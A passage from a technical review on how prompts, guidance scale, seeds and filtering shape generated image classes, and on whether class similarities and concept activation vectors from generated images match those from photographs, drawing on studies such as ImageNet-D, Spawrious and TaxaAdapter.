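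Relying on one encoder can also produce false alarms. A feature might respond less to a generated bird feeder because the texture of the wood is wrong, even though the feeder is clearly visible. The scene-recognition network discussed earlier behaved somewhat like this, with most of its hidden neurons less active on generated images. Repeating the analysis with a different encoder would help, because features in both encoders should respond less if the bird feeder is really missing. Comparing two halves of the photographs would also help, by showing how large δ becomes without a generator.

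## How prompts, guidance and filtering change a generated class

A researcher can make a generated class more varied, less varied or wrong without changing the generator. The class name, the rest of the prompt, the guidance scale, the starting noise and the rule for discarding images all affect which images end up in a class such as "husky".

### Names that mean something else

In ImageNet, "papillon" is a breed of small dog, but Stable Diffusion generated butterflies when Sariyildiz, Alahari and colleagues (2022) used the word as a prompt in *Fake it till you make it*. According to the paper's supplementary material, "green mamba" produced some cars as well as snakes, and "walking stick" produced some sticks as well as the insect. In *Diversity and Diffusion*, Marwood, Baluja and Alon (2023) prompted Stable Diffusion 1.5 with "drake", which is a duck in ImageNet, and it generated images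 of the musician Drake.

Anyone who looks at the images will notice this. A researcher who doesn't look will find the generated papillons near the butterflies and far from the chihuahuas, and may mistake that for a fact about the tested model.

Sometimes the photographs represent a class less well than the generated images do. ImageNet's "whiskey jugs" are clay jars with distinctive labels, while the generator also produces other kinds of jug. That mismatch reflects how people collected ImageNet more than it reflects the generator.

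Marwood and colleagues looked for ambiguous names by generating 50 images for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes and running them through a classifier trained on ImageNet. They reviewed the 300 classes with the lowest accuracy and reworded the 105 prompts for which ambiguity was the only problem. Then they trained new classifiers on 1,200 generated images per class. Accuracy on photographs was 23.0% with the original names and 26.3% with the reworded ones. Only about a tenth of the classes had changed, so if accuracy on the others stayed the same, accuracy on the reworded classes rose by about 30 points on average.

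Sariyildiz and colleagues tried an automatic remedy, adding to the prompt a broader category or a definition from WordNet, the lexical database that supplies ImageNet's classes. "Papillon, toy spaniel" produces dogs, but "Shih-Tzu, toy dog" produces many dog-shaped toys, and "boathouse, shed" produces sheds that aren't on the water. Someone therefore still has to check the results.

Some classes fail even when the name is clear. Marwood and colleagues got shapeless objects for "hammer", and screws, nuts and bolts for "nail". The "nail" error is more dangerous because an automatic check would miss it. When CLIP picked the closest of the 1,000 class prompts for each image, it picked "nail" for 84% of the generated "nail" images but only 58% of the photographs of nails.

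Generated images are also less reliable for closely related species. The male fiddler crab has one huge claw, which is prominent in the photographs. Sariyildiz and colleagues found that the generated fiddler crabs didn't consistently have it, and that they varied in shape and colour more than a single species seems to. A model tested on these images might appear to confuse fiddler crabs with rock crabs when the images themselves don't distinguish the two. The generated dog breeds were better, possibly because the internet has so many pictures of dogs.

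### The words around the name

The prompt "a photo of a husky" may be no safer than "husky" alone. In a test with 100 ImageNet classes, classifiers trained on generated images correctly classified 64.8% of photographs when the prompt was the class name alone and 59.5% when it began with "a photo of". Kopf and colleagues chose a longer photographic wording for CoSy because it gave the highest average similarity to photographs, but a set of nearly identical, typical huskies could also score well on that measure.

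Marwood and colleagues found that changing the prompt from "school bus" to "yellow school bus" roughly halved the spread of the generated images in CLIP's embedding space, even though most of the buses were presumably yellow already.

Sariyildiz and colleagues also placed every class in each of 365 scenes, with prompts of the form "papillon, toy spaniel inside a kitchen". This made the images more varied, but some no longer showed their subject. A prompt for a red fox could produce a reddish produce stand, and a prompt for a pirate could produce a pirate-themed bedroom. Such images shift a class centroid towards the scenes, and since every class gets the same scenes, the classes will look more alike than they are.

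Even when every image shows the intended animal, using the same backgrounds for every class removes associations that exist in photographs. Real huskies, for example, probably appear in snow more often than real chihuahuas do. Removing that difference helps test whether a model recognises the animal itself, but makes the images unsuitable for studying how the model arranges real photographs in its representation space.

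### Guidance and the spread of a class

Marwood and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion's default guidance scale of 7.5 produced well-lit, highly saturated and professionally composed images, unlike many ImageNet photographs. At 1.0, the images were mostly incoherent. The researchers settled on 2.5 and regenerated the whole set. For a further set, they gave each image its own prompt by adding random words describing looks, size, position and style.

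To measure how varied each set was, they used what they call the *centroid distance*:

centroid distance = average of (1 − cos(e, m))²

Here e is the CLIP embedding of an image, m is the centroid of its class, and cos is cosine similarity. The average is taken over the images in each class and then over the classes.

| Images | Centroid distance (× 10⁻⁵) | Accuracy on photographs after training on these images | Accuracy of an ImageNet-trained classifier on these images |
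|---|---|---|---|
| Original names, guidance 7.5 | not given | 23.0% | 68.5% |
| Reworded names, guidance 7.5 | 1.23 | 26.3% | 72.2% |
| Reworded names, guidance 2.5 | 2.05 | 43.4% | 59.2% |
| Varied prompts | 2.49 | 45.3% | 50.9% |
| ImageNet photographs | 2.98 | 80.8% | 80.8% |

(The published distances are too small for this formula. ImageNet photographs have an average cosine similarity of about 0.84 to the centroids, which implies a distance of nearly 0.03 instead of 0.00003. Perhaps the calculation divided by the 1,000 classes twice. If so, the rows are still comparable with one another.)

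Once the class names are clear, the last two columns of the table move in opposite directions. More varied images are better for training, but the ImageNet classifier is less accurate on them. A test of that classifier could give an accuracy of 72.2% or 50.9% on the same 1,000 classes, depending on the settings. The default guidance gives 72.2%, which is closer to the classifier's 80.8% on photographs, but this is probably partly luck. Images that are too typical raise the accuracy and images that show the wrong thing lower it, so the two errors partly cancel.

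Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023), in *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, measured the effect of guidance with the *Vendi score*, which Friedman and Dieng introduced in *The Vendi Score* (2022). It estimates how many different images a set effectively contains. For n images, make a table of the similarity between every pair, with 1 for identical images, and divide it by n. The eigenvalues λ of that table add up to 1, and

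Vendi score = exp(−Σ λ log λ)

As *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026) explains, the score is 1 if all the images are identical and n if they are all completely dissimilar. If 50 of 100 images are copies of one picture and 50 are copies of an unrelated one, the two nonzero eigenvalues are both 0.5 and the score is 2. With 90 copies of one and 10 of the other, the score is 1.38.

Stein and colleagues ran a generator trained on ImageNet at guidance scales of 1.5 (weak) and 4 (strong). Using DINOv2 embeddings and 100 images per class, they found an average within-class score of 15.93 for ImageNet photographs, 14.17 for weak guidance and 5.61 for strong guidance. These scores depend heavily on the embedding model. With MAE embeddings, even the photographs scored 1.10, so only scores from the same embedding model are comparable.

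The strongly guided images were more convincing individually, though. People trying to tell generated images from photographs were wrong 33.0% of the time with strong guidance and 28.6% with weak guidance. A researcher who picks a guidance scale by looking at images one at a time will therefore tend to choose one that makes the class too narrow.

A single score for the whole dataset can hide the problem. When Stein and colleagues pooled 50,000 images from all classes, strong guidance raised the score from 89.0 to 129.9 with Inception embeddings and from 27.6 to 31.9 with CLIP, but lowered it slightly with DINOv2. The pooled score includes differences between classes as well as within them, so the increases fit the toy example from Ho and Salimans, in which guidance made each class tighter and pushed the classes apart. A researcher measuring how well a model separates huskies from wolves could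 get a better result just by raising the guidance.

### Choosing the starting noise

Reusing the same list of random seeds for every class can create false similarities between classes. Earlier work cited in *Initialization is Half the Battle* (Li, Liu and Kawaguchi, 2026) linked the starting noise to particular regions of the finished image, so a husky and a wolf generated from the same seed may share a layout. This is useful for comparing two prompts image by image, but with only a few images per class, it could make the class centroids look closer than they should.

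Li and colleagues increase variety by adjusting the starting noise. Before denoising begins, the generator roughly estimates the final picture from the noise, once with the prompt and once without. The distance between the two estimates measures how strongly the prompt affects the image from that starting point. Across 1,000 prompts, images tended to be less varied when this effect was stronger, with a rank correlation of −0.4. The method therefore shifts the noise towards points where the prompt has a weaker effect. It also shrinks the noise slightly and adds a little fresh noise, so that the result still resembles ordinary starting noise. One such step adds about 3% to the generation time.

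They tested this on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with ten images for each ImageNet class. The average within-class Vendi score rose from 4.27 to 4.69, out of a possible 10. Density fell from 0.706 to 0.670, which suggests that the generated images crowded less around the real ones. Coverage barely changed, from 0.596 to 0.597.

### Whether the added variety is the right kind

The flat coverage suggests that most of the added variety didn't supply what the generated images had been missing. Recall, another measure, rose from 0.503 to 0.569, but it uses neighbourhoods around the generated images, which grow when those images spread out. More real images can then fall inside them even if no generated image has moved closer to a real one. Coverage avoids this problem by using neighbourhoods around the real images, but it isn't decisive either, because Räisä and colleagues showed that it can miss a difference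 in spread.

Neither the Vendi score nor the centroid distance compares the generated images with photographs, so neither can show whether a generated class matches the real one. A set of fiddler crabs with the wrong claws and impossible colours would score well on both.

Marwood and colleagues' results also suggest that some kinds of variety are more useful than others. Lowering the guidance increased the centroid distance by 0.82 and accuracy on photographs by 17 points. Varying the prompts increased the distance by another 0.44 but accuracy by only 2 points. Lowering the guidance may already have achieved the easy gains, or random words such as "ugly" and "overexposed" may not vary a class in the ways it varies in real life. The captions that Adamkiewicz and colleagues used have an advantage here because they describe real photographs.

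In an appendix to the same paper, Marwood and colleagues computed CLIP centroids from each set of images and assigned every ImageNet validation photograph to the nearest one. Centroids made from photographs gave the right class 75.1% of the time, compared with 60.8% for generated images at the default guidance, 61.2% at the lower guidance and 61.4% with varied prompts. More variety can help a probe find a realistic boundary, but here it apparently did very little to correct the centroids, even though the spread of the images had doubled.

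### Keeping the images that models recognise

Many pipelines discard images that a model doesn't recognise. This removes butterflies from the papillon class, but it also removes unusual papillons.

In the earlier example, huskies and wolves lie on a single axis with averages of 0 and 2, and the tested model, whose boundary is at 1, is right 84.1% of the time. If the generator reproduces both animals perfectly but the researcher keeps only the images that the model classifies correctly, accuracy rises to 100%. The average husky moves to −0.29 and the average wolf to 2.29, so the gap between the centroids grows from 2 to 2.58. Filtering with a different model has a similar but weaker effect, as long as the two models tend to misclassify similar images.

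Keeping only the failures changes the classes even more. The remaining huskies average 1.53 and the remaining wolves 0.47, which puts each class on the other's side of the boundary. People do build tests this way, although nobody would use such a set to compare centroids.

In *ImageNet-D*, Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2024) set out to find images that make vision models fail. They used Stable Diffusion 2.1 to generate 113 kinds of object with 468 backgrounds, 47 textures and 32 materials, using prompts such as "a backpack in the wheat field" and "a knitted backpack". These images turned out to be easy for a CLIP model, which recognised about 94% of them, compared with 75% of ImageNet photographs.

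The dataset includes only images that three versions of CLIP and a ResNet-50 all misclassified. People then checked that the named object was recognisable, or at least that the object shown could serve the same purpose. This left 4,835 images. A ResNet-101, which was not used in the selection, scored 12.6% on them and 67.7% on ImageNet. Another version of CLIP scored 21.9% on them and 68.0% on ImageNet.

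The failures carried over to models that hadn't helped to choose the images, so they aren't specific to the four that had. But the low scores don't show that unusual backgrounds and materials are hard for models, because the full pool contained the same backgrounds and materials and was easy. As a control, Zhang and colleagues selected ImageNet photographs in the same way. The CLIP model that scored 21.9% on ImageNet-D scored 11.1% on those photographs. Some of the photographs probably have wrong labels, and selecting for failures would increase their share, but the comparison suggests that selection accounts for most of the drop in accuracy.

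The selection also affected the test of models that answer questions about images. These models had to choose between the correct label and the wrong label that CLIP scored highest. LLaVa, one of these models, was right 49.7% of the time, which is about chance. This shows that LLaVa often makes CLIP's mistakes too, but not how accurate it would be with a different pair of labels.

Filtering can equally distort conclusions drawn from explanations. CLIP classified an ImageNet-D image of a bench in a swimming pool as swimming trunks, and an attribution map for that prediction might well highlight the water. But the filter had already removed the images in which CLIP correctly identified a bench despite the pool. Even if most maps for ImageNet-D highlighted the background, they would therefore not show that CLIP generally relies on backgrounds. Measuring how often a model does so requires all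 the generated images from before filtering, or a random sample of them.

### Planting a false cue on purpose

Controlling the prompt also lets researchers deliberately train a model to rely on a spurious cue, such as the background. In *Spawrious*, Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023) used Stable Diffusion 1.4 to generate bulldogs, dachshunds, labradors and corgis on six backgrounds: desert, jungle, dirt, snow, beach and mountain. Their prompt template also varied the fur, pose and time of day. They then ran a captioning model on the images and kept those whose captions contained important words such as "dog". The full benchmark has about 152,000 images.

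In one of the hard versions, most training images show each breed against its own background: bulldogs in the jungle, dachshunds on mountains, labradors in snow and corgis in the desert. These pairings make up 97% of one group of training images and 87% of another, and the remaining images show the dogs on a beach. In the test images, the breeds swap backgrounds, so all the dachshunds, for example, are in snow.

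Classifiers were right 98% to 99% of the time on new images with the training backgrounds. When the backgrounds were rearranged, a ResNet-50 with ordinary training scored 71.3%. The wrong answers tended to be the classes associated with the backgrounds. One model's most common mistake was calling a dachshund a labrador, as one would expect if it associated snow with labradors.

This gives explanation methods something definite to find. If a model misclassifies a dachshund in the snow as a labrador, a good attribution map should usually highlight the snow. The images' generated look matters less than in most of the earlier examples because the training and test images are both generated. Researchers still use the dataset, and *eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)* (2026) tests an explanation-based training method on it.

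The labels are only partly verified. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) used a segmentation model to outline the dog in each image, and the model failed in fewer than 0.1% of cases. Nearly all the images therefore contain a dog, but neither this test nor searching the captions for "dog" confirms the breed.

A more serious problem is that the prompt may change the dog as well as the background. The generator may draw fluffier dogs in the snow or leaner ones in the desert, and a model could then learn the coat instead of the snow. An attribution map that highlighted the dog would be correct, but the researcher would mark it wrong. To check for this, a researcher can use the outlines to cut out the dachshunds, paste them onto other backgrounds, and see whether the model still calls them labradors.

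## Whether similarities between classes survive the change of dataset

A prompt that changes a dog's coat along with its background can also change which other animals the dog resembles. A researcher who uses synthetic images to claim that a model places wolves near huskies needs the similarities between classes to match those in real images. They can differ even if every synthetic image shows the right animal and the model labels them all correctly.

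### A style shared by some classes or all of them

Generated images often have a common look, and a vision model may register it. Suppose that on photographs the centroids for teapots and trout are perpendicular vectors a and b, each of length 1, so their cosine similarity is 0. The generator's look adds the same vector s to both, also of length 1 and perpendicular to both. The similarity becomes

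(a + s)·(b + s) / (‖a + s‖ ‖b + s‖) = 1 / (√2 × √2) = 0.5

The tested model now represents teapots and trout as moderately similar, although neither class has changed. If s had length 2, their similarity would be 0.8.

If generating the images adds the same style vector s to every class centroid, the error is fairly harmless. The distance between two centroids doesn't change, because s cancels when one is subtracted from the other. Cosine similarities do change. Suppose the centroids have length 1 on photographs, and s has length 1 and is perpendicular to all of them. A pair with similarity c on photographs then has similarity (c + 1)/2 on generated images, so every similarity below 1 rises but their order stays the same. Subtracting the average of all the centroids from each one removes s.

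A style that only some classes share is much harder to remove. For example, a generator might show six dog breeds in studio portraits and six kinds of fish in blue water. If the twelve class vectors and two style vectors are mutually perpendicular unit vectors, no two classes are similar before the styles are added.

| | Two dogs, or two fish | A dog and a fish |
|---|---|---|
| No styles | 0 | 0 |
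| No styles, mean subtracted | −0.09 | −0.09 |
| With styles | 0.50 | 0 |
| With styles, mean subtracted | 0.29 | −0.41 |

Subtracting the mean doesn't help, because it widens the gap between the two kinds of pair from 0.50 to 0.71. Anyone who clusters these classes will find two groups that match biology, and will probably conclude that the model has learned the difference between mammals and fish. The mistake is easy to miss because the result is what people expect. Photographs have the same problem to some degree, since people often photograph fish in water, so the important question is whether the generator exaggerates it. Comparisons among the six dog classes are safer because they all share the portrait style.

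Real generators probably do more than add one style to every image. Marwood and colleagues assigned photographs to the nearest class centroid and found that centroids from generated images were clearly less accurate than centroids from photographs. A perpendicular style shared by all 1,000 classes would not have caused that drop, because it would have changed a photograph's squared distance to every centroid by the same amount. At least some classes must have shifted in directions that the other classes did not.

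### How well similarities between models carry over

Ciernik and colleagues (2025), in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, studied whether similarities between models, rather than classes, are consistent across datasets. They ran 64 vision models on 23 datasets, including everyday objects, flowers, aircraft, satellite pictures and medical scans. For each dataset, they used centred kernel alignment (CKA) to measure how similarly each pair of models arranged the images, which gave 2,016 similarities. They then correlated these similarities between every pair of datasets.

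The lists of similarities between pairs of models from different datasets had an average correlation of 0.756, with a standard deviation of 0.124. The similarities themselves often changed a lot, especially for pairs that were neither very alike nor very different, but the order of the pairs mostly held. A list from one dataset typically accounts for only about 57% of the variation in the list from another (the square of the average correlation).

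Training method made the most difference. Similarities were most consistent among self-supervised models, which learn from images without labels, and least consistent in comparisons involving models trained to predict class labels. Consistency was lowest when these label-trained models were paired with models trained to match images with text, such as CLIP. Architecture mattered little, and model size somewhat more. Ciernik and colleagues suggest that training on labels or captions ties a model's features to particular categories, which makes them less useful for images of other things. Another possible explanation they give is that the layer researchers usually read from a self-supervised model may be further from the task it was trained on. Training method also overlaps with training data in their sample (all the models trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet, had used labels),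 so the effects of the two are hard to separate completely.

Agreement also depended on which datasets were compared. Collections of varied everyday photographs agreed well with one another, while the aircraft photographs and some of the medical images agreed poorly with almost all the other datasets. None of the 23 datasets came from a text-to-image generator, so the study doesn't show how well generated images would agree with the others.

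More importantly, these are similarities between models, and they can stay the same while the similarities between classes change. If studio lighting makes all 64 models represent the dog breeds as more alike, the models will still resemble one another about as much as before.

### The comparison that is missing

A simple, direct test would correlate class similarities measured on photographs with those measured on generated images of the same classes. None of the studies cited here does this. As with neuron labels, the researcher would also need a second set of photographs as a baseline.

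Even then, a single correlation could be misleading. In the example of six dogs and six fish, two animals of the same group might have an average similarity of 0.5 on photographs, and a dog and a fish an average of 0, with a standard deviation of 0.1 around each average. If the generated images reproduced those averages and that spread, but the individual deviations were random and unrelated to those on photographs, the two lists of similarities would still correlate at about 0.86. Nearly all of that correlation would come from the difference between dogs and fish, which nobody doubted. To support a claim about wolves and huskies, the researcher would need the correlation among dog-like animals alone.

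### Two synthetic versions of 32 materials

*Material fictions* (Zhao, Stumpel and colleagues, 2026) came fairly close to a direct comparison, but with people instead of a vision model and renderings instead of photographs. One set of images showed a sphere for each of 32 materials, such as chrome and blue acrylic, rendered from other researchers' measurements of how the real surface reflects light. DALL-E 2 and Midjourney v2 generated two more sets from prompts such as "a blue acrylic sphere".

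The results come from 120 people, who each saw only one set of images. They saw three at a time and chose which of the outer two was more like the middle one in material. An algorithm then placed the materials on a map so that the distances between them matched as many of these choices as possible.

Zhao and colleagues compared two maps by choosing a direction in each so that the materials' positions along the two directions correlated as strongly as possible. Because this picks the best match, even unrelated maps will usually score above zero. The rendered spheres and DALL-E 2's spheres scored 0.28, which is no better than chance. The rendered spheres and Midjourney's scored 0.55, a weak but statistically significant relationship. The two generators scored 0.07 with each other, so switching generators could change the similarities about as much as switching from rendered to generated images.

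Some of this was caused by the names. "Cherry" meant cherry wood in the original measurements, but both generators generated images of the fruit. For "Ipswich pine", Midjourney generated a sphere in front of a pine forest. The rendered spheres were also unusually plain, because the measurements describe how a uniform surface reflects light and leave out visible texture such as wood grain.

A second experiment gave a much more encouraging result. It used Stable Diffusion 1.5 with ControlNet, an add-on that makes an image follow a given depth map, to generate the materials on three more complicated shapes. The maps for the three shapes correlated at 0.76 to 0.84 with one another and at 0.57, 0.62 and 0.73 with the map of the rendered spheres. They also matched DALL-E 2's map fairly well, but not Midjourney's. Because some generated sets matched the rendered one, the study doesn't show that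 similarities between generated materials are unrelated to those between rendered materials, although other generated sets didn't match.

The improvement may have come from fixing the shape, but the second experiment also changed the generator, the wording of the prompts and the task (people could now pick any two of the three images as the most alike). A match along the best direction may also mean only that both maps have a matt-to-shiny axis.

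Both kinds of image were synthetic, so the experiments don't test whether either agrees with photographs. Zhao and colleagues do compare their second map with one from an earlier study that used photographs. Wood, fabric, stone and metal sit in similar places on both maps, though plastic is somewhat shifted. This is reassuring, but the comparison is only by eye, and the two studies used different examples of each material.

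### What a generator draws for "dog"

Some classes contain other classes. The centroid for "dog" is an average of the centroids for the breeds, weighted by how often each breed appears, so its similarity to "wolf" depends on the mix. Suppose the dot product with the wolf centroid is 0.8 for huskies and 0.4 for every other breed. If 5% of the dogs in a set of photographs are huskies, the dot product for dogs as a whole is 0.42. If a generator draws a husky half the time, the dot product is 0.60, even if it draws every breed perfectly. This is a form of the narrowing described earlier, but here it moves the centroid as well as shrinking the class.

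Baryshnikov and Ryabinin (2023), in *Hypernymy Understanding Evaluation of Text-to-Image Models via WordNet Hierarchy*, measured how well generators handle general terms. WordNet links these terms to more specific ones, and ImageNet's 1,000 classes are among the most specific. The researchers generated 32 images for each general term above those classes and ran the images through an ImageNet classifier.

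Their first score, *In-Subtree Probability*, is the average probability that the classifier gives to the classes under the term. For "dog", that is the total for all the dog breeds. The second, the *Subtree Coverage Score*, measures whether the images spread over those classes:

coverage score = average over images of Σ p(k) log(p(k) / q(k))

Here p(k) is the probability that an image shows kind k, assuming it shows one of the kinds under the term, and q(k) is the average of p(k) over all the images. If the images are split evenly among four breeds, and each clearly shows one breed, the score is log 4, or about 1.39. The score is 0 if p and q are identical for every image, which happens when all the images show the same breed or the same blend of four breeds.

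Averaged over all the terms, the first score ranged from 0.22 for Latent Diffusion and GLIDE to 0.35 for unCLIP, and Stable Diffusion 1.4 got 0.33. These scores are hard to interpret without photographs for comparison, even though they look very low. ImageNet doesn't include every kind of clothing, for example, so a good picture of a garment it leaves out lowers the generator's score. The coverage scores have the same limitation. Stable Diffusion 1.4 had the highest, at 0.26 out of a maximum of 1, but nobody computed the score for a set of real photographs.

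ImageNet includes two of the four varieties of Belgian sheepdog, the long-haired black groenendael and the short-haired fawn malinois. Stable Diffusion 1.4 generated only groenendaels. A researcher who used those images would probably find that Belgian sheepdogs resemble other black dogs, and would miss how much a malinois looks like a German shepherd.

Researchers can control the mix of breeds by prompting for each one by name, but only if the generator produces distinct images for each breed.

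### Species that look like their relatives

Image generators often fail to depict the wild species they are prompted for. In *TaxaAdapter*, Khurana, Karimi Monsefi and colleagues (2026) generated images of 156 species of plants, animals and fungi and checked them with a classifier trained on real photographs. The classifier recognised the intended species in 1.1% of images from Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2.1% from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and 2.8% from FLUX.1-dev. On a second set of 500 species, the rates for the same generators were between 9% and 12%. Many of the images looked like photographs but showed the wrong species.

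The classifier can recognise generated images when the species is right, even though it had never seen one before. Khurana and colleagues also built an add-on for Stable Diffusion 1.5 that feeds it embeddings from BioCLIP, a version of CLIP trained on species, and the classifier recognised 59.8% of the resulting images. Resemblance to the classifier's training photographs can't explain much of this result. The add-on had learned from similar photographs, which might have made its images easier to recognise, but Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large reached only 4.1% after ordinary fine-tuning, though its images had become considerably more like the photographs overall.

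(Dog breeds are likely to be easier, since there are so many captioned pictures of them. The dataset also labels each species with a chain of scientific names from kingdom down to species, and a generator might do better with "Brewer's sparrow".)

Khurana and colleagues think that generators mainly learn broad categories such as "bird" or "fish". If so, generated images would exaggerate the similarity between species in the same family. For example, suppose each species is represented by the sum of two perpendicular vectors of length 1, one shared by its whole family and one of its own. On photographs, two species from the same family then have a cosine similarity of 0.5. If the generator gets the family right but reproduces only a fifth of what is distinctive about each species, their similarity rises to 1/1.04, or 0.96, while species from different families still have a similarity of 0.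 The families would be more clearly separated than in photographs, but the similarities would reveal almost nothing about which sparrows resemble each other. The accuracy figures don't prove that this happens, because they don't record whether misclassified images are at least assigned to the right family. Repeating the test at the level of genus and family would show whether it does.

Teaching a generator the taxonomic hierarchy improves its images of species but also builds in an assumption about which species are similar. *TaxaDiffusion* (2025) trains Stable Diffusion in stages, from kingdom down to species. Lions and hyenas share a label until training reaches the family level, so the generator learns what carnivores have in common before it learns how they differ. It can then draw species with very few training photographs, including a butterflyfish with only one, by using what it learned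 from related species. Even if the images are good, a researcher who used them to test whether a vision model groups butterflyfish by genus would be measuring the assumption built into them.

### Using CLIP to measure images that depend on CLIP

Similar circularity can arise through the prompt. Many generators, including Stable Diffusion 1.5, use CLIP's text encoder. If that encoder gives "husky" and "wolf" similar vectors, the generator receives similar inputs and may produce similar animals. If the researcher then measures the similarity of the images with CLIP, whose image encoder was trained to match images to the text encoder's vectors for their captions, the result may partly reflect how similar the vectors for the two words are. The measured similarity could be high even if the animals themselves looked quite different.

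The positions of words in a text encoder seem to have a moderate influence on what appears in the generated picture. For each general term, Baryshnikov and Ryabinin measured how similar its embedding in CLIP's text encoder is to those of the more specific terms beneath it. Across terms, this similarity correlated at about 0.40 with how often Stable Diffusion 1.4, which uses that encoder, generated something that belonged under the term. However, the correlation may arise because terms that are easy to draw are also easy for the encoder.

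For the second step, the best evidence comes from a slightly different measurement, CLIP's score for how well an image matches its prompt. Rambhatla and Misra (2023), in *SelfEval*, compared two generators with text encoders from two different CLIP models, ViT-L/14 and ViT-H/14. On all three sets of prompts they tried, each generator got the higher score when its own CLIP model did the scoring. They also give figures for MID, a measure of how much information CLIP's embeddings of the images and the prompts share:

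| Text encoder in the generator | MID using ViT-B/32 | MID using ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14 | 27.77 | 25.70 |
| ViT-H/14 | 29.25 | 23.53 |

Rambhatla and Misra treat higher values as better in their text, so the generator with the ViT-L/14 encoder ranks below the other generator when a third CLIP model is used for scoring, but above it when its own is used. An arrow in their table marks lower values as better, which would reverse these rankings. The MID figures would then no longer favour a shared encoder, but the ranking would still depend on which CLIP model was used. They suspect that images keep some trace of the text encoder, but they didn't test this. The generator may also make the same errors as its encoder on certain words, so that the matching CLIP model scores the resulting images as correct.

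The effect doesn't seem overwhelming. The same paper compares generators that use a CLIP text encoder with generators that use T5, a language model trained only on text, in ten tests of skills such as counting and colour. In eight tests, CLIP's score agreed with human raters about which generator was better, usually the one with T5. In the other two, CLIP's score favoured the generator with the CLIP encoder. In the colour test, the generator with CLIP scored 0.85 against 0.80, although people preferred the one with T5 by 69 votes to 27.

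All of this concerns matching images to text, so applying it to similarities between classes is an extrapolation, but a fairly natural one. It also limits what can be learned from *Do I look like a "cat.n.01" to you?*, a benchmark by Moskvoretskii, Lobanova and colleagues (2025) that tests eleven generators on WordNet terms. Its two most relevant scores use CLIP to measure how similar an image is to the words for the more general terms above its own and for the sibling terms beside it. A picture of a husky can therefore score well with the words "working dog" without lying near pictures of other working dogs. SDXL-Turbo came first on most of these scores, while people preferred images from FLUX and Playground, and Moskvoretskii and colleagues acknowledge that the scores may be biased towards CLIP.

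Measuring similarity with a model that was never trained on text avoids the most direct form of the problem. Khurana and colleagues' species classifier does this by using embeddings from DINOv2, which was trained on images alone. The generator may still have drawn two animals alike because their names are alike, and their DINOv2 embeddings will then be similar too.

When CLIP itself is the tested model, researchers cannot leave it out, but they can correlate the text encoder's similarities between class names with the similarities between the generated classes, then do the same with photographs. Some correlation is normal even for photographs, because CLIP learned from captions and because things with related names often look alike. A clearly higher correlation for the generated images would suggest that part of their class structure came from the words.

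## Whether explanations agree on generated and real images

Even when a model recognises a generated husky and places it near the right neighbours, an explanation based on generated images could identify different evidence from one based on photographs. Astolfi and colleagues tested this by comparing concept activation vectors (CAVs) from photographs with CAVs from generated images.

The real concept images were 3,860 photographs of 41 concepts, with 50 to 120 per concept, taken from ImageNet, web searches and two collections of textures and materials. Flux 1.1 Schnell, GPT-Image-1 and Stable Diffusion (SD) 3.5 Medium each generated 200 images per concept. The tested models were four classifiers trained on ImageNet. Each concept was paired with an ImageNet class, such as "striped" with zebras and "leather" with trench coats. The images of these classes were always photographs.

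### How similar the concept directions are

A convolutional classifier turns an image into a stack of *feature maps*, grids that each record where some pattern appears. Averaging each map over the image gives one number per map. To get a CAV, Astolfi and colleagues averaged each of these numbers over the concept's images and subtracted its average over a set of random images.

Suppose a network has only three feature maps. Striped photographs average 5, 2 and 1 on them, and random images average 2, 2 and 2, so the CAV is (3, 0, −1). If generated striped images average 5, 4 and 2, their CAV is (3, 2, 0). The cosine similarity of the two is

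cos = (3×3 + 0×2 + (−1)×0) / (√10 × √13) = 0.79

In the study, the average cosine between the generated and real concept activation vectors (CAVs) was 0.54 for both Flux and GPT-Image-1 and 0.59 for SD 3.5. The cosines varied widely between concepts. "Waffled" scored above 0.8 with all three generators, while "fin" scored between 0.15 and 0.32. "Cloister" scored 0.85 with Flux and 0.89 with SD 3.5, but only 0.39 with GPT-Image-1. Layout accounts for part of the mismatch. When the researchers kept the position of each pattern instead of averaging over positions, the average cosine fell to about 0.44 for Flux, 0.45 for GPT-Image-1 and 0.53 for SD 3.5.

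The prompts probably account for some more of the disagreement. Every object had the same prompt template, which asked for the object in action and in its natural setting. This makes little sense for "a cast iron", which scored between 0.16 and 0.31. The word "fin" was also ambiguous, since a fin could belong to a fish, a shark or a diver.

The low cosines may also reflect the general look of generated images, because both CAVs subtract the same random images, which are presumably photographs. CoSy's photographed controls cause the same problem, and using random images from the same generator would cancel the look in both cases. Even if the generator reproduces the concept perfectly, the cosine falls to 1/√(1 + 1.5²), or 0.55, when the look adds a vector perpendicular to the real CAV and 1.5 times as long. *Concept activation vectors* (2025) also warns that CAVs can depend strongly on the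 somewhat arbitrary choice of non-concept images.

### A second set of photographs for comparison

Ramaswamy and colleagues had found that even CAVs from two photographic collections can differ greatly, so an agreement of 0.54 is hard to interpret without a baseline from photographs alone. The best baseline would be the agreement between CAVs from two halves of the real set.

Astolfi and colleagues drew two non-overlapping subsets of equal size from one concept's images, computed a concept activation vector (CAV) from each, and measured the cosine similarity between the two. They repeated this with larger subsets. The similarity rose with subset size for both photographs and generated images, but at every size it was higher for generated images.

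This would be expected if generated images vary less. Suppose the images of a concept scatter around their centroid with total variance V, measured relative to the squared length of the CAV. Two CAVs, each computed from u images, then have a typical cosine of about 1/(1 + V/u), ignoring error in the random images. With 50 images, V = 20 gives 0.71 and V = 5 gives 0.91. Less varied images therefore give more repeatable CAVs, but those CAVs could all be wrong in the same way.

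The same study also compared the images with CLIP, which puts a rough number on the gap. Photographs of a concept had an average similarity of 0.74 with one another and between 0.67 and 0.71 with generated images of it. The difference between those figures is small. However, generated images had similarities of 0.86 to 0.91 among themselves, and that matters for the centroids. If all these figures are averages over pairs of images, the cosine between the real and generated centroids is roughly

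(real–generated similarity) / √(real–real similarity × generated–generated similarity)

For Flux this gives 0.67/√(0.74 × 0.86), or 0.84, and for the other two generators 0.86 and 0.88. Two large random samples of the same photographs would get 1. So the centroids do differ, although much of the dissimilarity between individual images is just the normal variety of photographs. (These cosines aren't comparable with those of the CAVs, which subtract the average of the random images first.)

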